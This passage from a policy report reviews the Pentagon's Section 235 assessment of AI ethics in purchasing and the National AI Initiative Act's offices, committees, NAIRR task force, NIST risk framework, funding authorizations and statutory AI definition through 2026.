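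- whether to hire outside consultants to fill any gaps;
- how far existing purchasing procedures encouraged or required officials to consult experts from several disciplines;
- how to measure the extent to which those experts took part.

The assessment also had to consider how best to apply ethical standards in purchasing and supply chains. Within 30 days of completing it, the secretary had to brief the defense committees on the results, including any deficiencies and the resources needed to fix them.

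Section 235 set no purchasing standard. It did not define "ethically and responsibly developed", bar the Pentagon from buying AI that fell short, or require anything of suppliers. The commission had likewise proposed only that agencies assess themselves, but its version of the assessment also covered their resources for documenting AI systems, which Section 235 did not mention.

The House bill had assigned the assessment to the JAIC's proposed board of directors. The Act assigned it to the secretary of defense instead. This gave the assessment more authority but took it away from a body that might have pressed for action on the results.

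### Did the assessment lead to purchasing rules?

It is unclear whether the Pentagon finished the assessment on time or what it found. Section 235 required a briefing to the committees but not a public report, so the Pentagon may have shared the results only with Congress.

Alka Patel, who led the JAIC's work on AI ethics, said in January 2021 that the Act's new requirements could "inform and support" its efforts to put the principles into practice, according to Nextgov's *How the Pentagon’s AI Center Aims to Advance ‘Responsible AI Literacy’* (2021). Perkins Coie reported that some AI contract requirements already included the principles, including those for recent JAIC purchases of testing and data preparation services.

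In June 2021, the month the assessment was due, the center asked companies, universities and individuals to describe their expertise in responsible AI. JAIC's *Request for Information (RFI) Release* said the replies would help it plan future purchases and staffing and identify experts for the whole department. This fits Section 235's question about outside consultants, though the timing may be a coincidence.

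The Pentagon published a responsible AI strategy in June 2022. GAO's June 2023 audit of AI purchasing, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that the Pentagon still had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. It intended to write some but had no concrete plan or timeline. The Army, Navy and Air Force had no guidance of their own either, and military officials told the auditors that such guidance would help them.

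Purchasing officials did have informal material to consult. The MIT AI Accelerator's *AI Acquisition Guidebook* (2022), for example, advised program managers on contract strategy, testing AI products and delivering them to users. The CDAO ran Tradewind, a marketplace meant to speed up AI purchases. Its advice to buyers stressed intellectual property and data rights. GAO classed guidebooks and checklists as "resources", distinct from guidance such as departmental instructions and directives.

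GAO recommended that the Pentagon issue guidance for the whole department and that each of the three military departments then write its own. All four agreed. The Pentagon promised an instruction by September 2024, and the Air Force expected to finish its guidance by January 2026. In April 2026 GAO still listed all four recommendations as open. But its progress notes dated from about 2023 and 2024, so the Pentagon may have done more than they show.

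### Was an assessment the right first step?

Congress had a reasonable case for starting with an assessment. The principles were less than a year old and very general, and a binding rule would have needed officials who could tell whether a product complied. Without such officials, the Pentagon would probably have relied on suppliers to certify their own products. The later trouble identifying the AI workforce suggests that the worry about expertise was justified. The briefing also gave the Pentagon a chance to tell Congress what money or staff it needed.

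The argument against this provision is that it required no action after the assessment. Even if the secretary had reported that the Pentagon lacked the necessary experts, the department could have kept buying AI as before. Congress could, for example, have required purchasing guidance within a year of the assessment without writing the standards itself. Section 1751 went further by providing for new guidance if its review found a need.

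The record up to 2023 mostly supports the critics. Two years after the deadline, the Pentagon had principles, a strategy and some helpful guidebooks, but no common instructions for the people signing contracts. The assessment may have influenced the 2022 strategy or individual purchases, but the Act did not require its results to be published, so it is hard to tell whether it did, and outsiders have little to hold the Pentagon to.

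### Section 234's management uses

GAO reported that by February 2022 the Pentagon had identified potential management uses for AI of the kind Section 234 called for, including resolving unmatched financial transactions and vetting people for security clearances. This does not show that the required pilot projects took place or saved any money.

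## What did the National AI Initiative Act set up, and what is left of it?

The Initiative Act, Division E of the Act, created a White House office, a committee of federal agencies and a committee of outside advisers to coordinate civilian AI work. It also gave four agencies programs in research, education and technical standards. Its best-known result is a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which is now under revision. Most of the other programs produced something, though often late. The law's spending authorizations ended with fiscal 2025.

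### A science committee bill

Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House science committee, introduced the Initiative Act as H.R. 6216 on March 12, 2020. The U.S. Congress' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) lists five co-sponsors, including Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's senior Republican. The commission's first quarterly memo cites a web page dated March 29, so the memo came out at least 17 days after the bill. The commission had called for more research money in November 2019 and may have helped the bill advance, but Division E as a whole was not its work.

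The main overlap is the NAIRR, the shared pool of computing power and data. NSCAI argued that companies held most of the computing power and large data sets that AI research needed, which left universities behind. It estimated that the computing for a leading model then cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. It wanted a task force to produce a plan within 180 days, followed by a five-year pilot with $25 million in its first year. The law provided for the task force but gave it much longer to produce a plan, and it authorized no money for a pilot.

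Even for this provision, the commission shares the credit. The commission's memo cited a similar call from 22 universities led by Stanford, and Stanford HAI says it had a leading role in shaping the provision.

### The office and the two committees

Section 5102 required the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office, to establish or designate a National AI Initiative Office. Under the United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), this office supports the two committees, acts as a point of contact on federal AI work and helps agencies use the results. It has no power over agencies' budgets. The law authorized no money specifically for the office, and some of its staff were expected to come on loan from other agencies.

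OSTP opened the office in January 2021, days after the Act became law. The office probably no longer works as a separate body. The House Science Committee's briefing paper for a January 2026 hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), describes OSTP itself as the Initiative's coordinator and does not mention the office. The government's page on the advisory committee still mentioned the office in July 2026, but only in a paraphrase of the statute.

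Section 5103 required a committee of agencies, which OSTP chairs jointly with the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) or the Energy Department in yearly rotation. It had three main tasks:

- write a strategic plan by January 1, 2023, and update it at least every three years;
- propose a coordinated AI budget each year;
- report to Congress each year on what the main agencies were spending.

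The White House published an updated plan for AI research in May 2023. NSF asked the public for ideas for the next version in April 2025. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, a government-wide strategy, recommended that OSTP lead the work. In January 2026, the House Science Committee still described the new version as a recommendation.

Section 5104 created the National AI Advisory Committee. The commerce secretary appoints its members from universities, companies, civil society and federal laboratories. The committee advises on subjects ranging from research spending to legal accountability for AI systems. Congress also asked it to assess progress toward artificial general intelligence, an unusual request in 2020. A subcommittee advises on AI in law enforcement, including facial recognition.

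The advisory committee's first report was due on January 1, 2022, but the Commerce Department did not name any members until that April (NIST, *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*). The department added four more in September 2024, for three-year terms (ExecutiveGov, 2024). On January 28, 2025, eight days after Trump returned to office, the committee voted for a draft report advising the new administration on ten areas of AI policy (Akin Gump, *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues*, 2025).

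The committee still formally exists but shows little sign of activity. In February 2025 the commerce secretary closed 14 advisory committees that the department had created at its own discretion, but Congress requires this one. It remains on the Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees* list and is not marked as terminated. As of July 2026, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page listed no scheduled meetings, and members' names were available only on request. The committee was still accepting nominations.

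### From a task force to a research pilot

Section 5106 gave the NAIRR task force 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organizations. They had to work out who would own and run the resource, what computing and data it needed, how to protect privacy and civil rights, and how to pay for it. The law allowed about 22 months from enactment to the final report, while the commission had proposed six months for a plan.

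The task force's final report, delivered in January 2023, proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, far more than the $25 million the commission had requested to start. Congress did not provide the $2.6 billion. NSF instead launched a pilot in 2024 that gives researchers and teachers computing time and data sets. Its partners include technology companies. After the Action Plan appeared, NSF announced a NAIRR Operations Center to expand on the pilot.

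In mid-2026, more than six years after the commission recommended a pilot of the NAIRR, researchers had one, but no statute guaranteed that it would continue. The CREATE AI Act would make the NAIRR permanent by establishing it in statute. The House science committee passed the bill in 2024, but it did not become law, and its sponsors had to reintroduce it in 2025. The committee reported that it approved the bill again in June 2026, by 29 votes to none.

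### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Section 5301 of the *National AI Initiative Act* (AGORA, 2021) gave it two years to work with companies and other agencies on a voluntary risk management framework for "trustworthy" AI. The framework had to offer ways to build trustworthy systems, assess them and reduce their risks. It also had to define terms such as safety, explainability, fairness and bias, and it could not require anyone to use a particular product.

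NIST released the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on January 26, 2023, which was 25 days after the deadline. The framework divides the work of managing AI risks into four functions. An organization sets out who is responsible for the risks ("govern"), identifies where and how it will use a system and whom the system could harm ("map"), tests for those harms ("measure"), and decides what to do about them ("manage"). The framework doesn't set a passing score or a limit on acceptable risk, so a bank and a hospital can both follow it and reach different decisions.

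NIST has since supplemented the framework with a companion playbook, a July 2024 profile on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), and an April 2026 concept note for operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

NIST is also revising the original framework. The Action Plan directed it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The statute requires the framework to define fairness and bias, so NIST can change those definitions but probably can't drop the subjects without an act of Congress.

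Section 5301 also gave NIST a year to write guidance on sharing data for AI research and on documenting the data sets used for training. Lawmakers evidently think there is more to do. In June 2026 the House science committee approved one bill that would direct NIST to write guidelines for preparing federal data for AI, and another for standard templates to document AI models.

### Research, education and the workforce study

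Section 5201 of the Act gave a legal basis to the AI research institutes that NSF was already running, but the Act made the program "subject to the availability of funds" and set no sum for it. In March 2020 the commission had proposed adding $100 million to the institutes. Each one studies either a single sector, such as health or farming, or a general problem, such as trustworthiness, and receives a renewable five-year award. By May 2023 NSF and its partners had funded 25 institutes, and NSF has added more since.

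Section 5105 called for a study of AI's effect on American workers, due by January 1, 2023. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, published it as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* in November 2024, nearly two years late. A study finished on time would have missed most of what followed the release of ChatGPT, which appeared only a month before the deadline.

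Section 5401 also directed NSF to award research grants, support AI teaching from kindergarten to university, and fund fellowships to help universities recruit AI faculty and to bring scholars of law and ethics into the field. NSF also had to test a faster way of awarding grants, with AI as the first topic, and establish national centers for technical education in AI. The requirement for those centers may not have satisfied everyone, since in June 2026 a Democratic member of the House science committee proposed allowing up to eight centers of AI excellence at community colleges and technical schools. The committee voted the proposal down.

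The Energy Department's program, under Section 5501, covers subjects that suit its national laboratories, such as large simulations, new computer hardware and the analysis of experimental data. It also covers safety, bias and explainability. The Act required the department to open its high-performance computers to this work. The department now runs three of the world's fastest supercomputers (Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan), but it ordered all three before the Act.

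Section 5303 required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather and ocean agency, to set up an AI center to coordinate projects, train staff and prepare the agency's data. NOAA created the center, but the Act authorized funding only for fiscal 2021, and the center's status in 2026 is unclear.

### What Congress authorized and what it paid

The Initiative Act authorized about $6.3 billion over five years, three-quarters of it for NSF. The table gives the rounded sums in millions of dollars.

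| Fiscal year | NSF | Energy Department | NIST | NOAA center | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 868.0 | 200.0 | 64.0 | 10.0 | 1,142.0 |
| 2022 | 911.4 | 214.0 | 70.4 | – | 1,195.8 |
| 2023 | 957.0 | 229.0 | 77.4 | – | 1,263.4 |
| 2024 | 1,004.8 | 245.0 | 85.2 | – | 1,335.0 |
| 2025 | 1,055.1 | 262.2 | 93.7 | – | 1,410.9 |

The yearly increases are 5% for NSF, 7% for the Energy Department and 10% for NIST. They are more gradual than the immediate doubling the commission wanted for non-defense AI research. The two plans are hard to compare directly because the commission's $2 billion also covered agencies that the Initiative Act left out, such as the National Institutes of Health and NASA.

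The authorization for fiscal 2021 came too late to guide that year's spending. The fiscal year had begun in October 2020, and its appropriations law took effect on December 27, five days before Congress overrode the veto.

For later years, the laws alone don't give enough detail to compare authorized amounts fully with appropriations. Congress funds NSF and the Energy Department's research mostly through broad accounts, with no line that matches Section 5401 or 5501, so an agency can spend more or less on AI without Congress voting on the difference. Congress did set a separate figure for NIST's new AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, allowing it up to $10 million in fiscal 2024. The Initiative Act had authorized $85.2 million for all of NIST's AI work that year. NIST had other money for AI, so the gap overstates the shortfall and gives only a rough idea of its scale.

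### A definition that spread

Section 5002 defines AI as a "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a physical or virtual environment, in pursuit of goals people have set. Such a system takes in information about its surroundings, turns it into a model by automated analysis and uses the model to suggest options. The wording closely follows a definition that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. Section 5002's definition is broad enough to cover both a chatbot and a program that forecasts electricity demand.

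Presidents of both parties have used the Act's definition of AI, which is in Section 5002. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI adopted it, and so did Donald Trump's January 2025 order that began replacing Biden's policy, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. A later Trump order, in Ballotpedia's *Unlocking Cures for Pediatric Cancer with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also refers to it. S. 3952, a Senate bill on voluntary AI standards, uses the same definition. New laws and orders therefore don't have to define AI again, and a change to Section 5002 could alter many of them at once.

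The September 29, 2026 order telling agencies to say "super intelligence" left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name*. It gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. That period ended on November 28, but a draft could not replace the definition in Section 5002 unless Congress enacted it.

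Official usage is mixed for now. NIST has retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence*, but the page still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still say AI. "Superintelligence" also usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, which is much narrower than AI. Few engineers would use the term for the electricity forecast, which is AI under the statute.

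The Initiative expires on January 1, 2031, ten years after enactment. NIST's duties will probably outlast it, because Congress wrote them into NIST's founding law.

### Did it do more than coordinate?

The Initiative Act can be criticized for coordinating and studying AI without regulating or funding it. The criticism is clearly right about regulation, because nothing in Division E requires a company to test a product, disclose how it works or compensate anyone it harms. Congress asked for advice on legal accountability but did not have to act on it.

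The law's defenders can reply that a framework that is voluntary under federal law may later become a legal standard, and to some extent this has happened. A 2025 Texas law lets a company avoid liability for a violation it finds through internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework.

NIST's role has also grown beyond the framework. The Biden administration placed the AI Safety Institute there in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center now goes by CAISSI, and in November 2026 it was seeking comments on how to measure the extra help people get from AI, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The Initiative Act had already made AI standards part of NIST's mission, though it did not create the center. An April 2026 draft bill from the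 Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), a California Democrat, would put the center into law and starts from the definitions in Section 5002.

It is less clear how much of this needed the Initiative Act. NSF's institutes predate the Act, and NIST published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014 under an executive order, so it could probably have written one for AI the same way. But executive orders are easy to revoke, as Biden's order on AI was. The statute gave NIST a deadline and a list of required contents that survived two changes of president, which is a modest achievement.

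The complaint about money is better founded. The Initiative Act only called for a study of its most expensive idea, the NAIRR, and its authorizations did not require anyone to spend money. Congress had not solved this problem by the summer of 2026. Roll Call (2026) reported that the House science committee agreed unanimously to put NIST's AI center into law but postponed changes to the funding. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, withdrew his own amendment to raise the center's authorization to $100 million.
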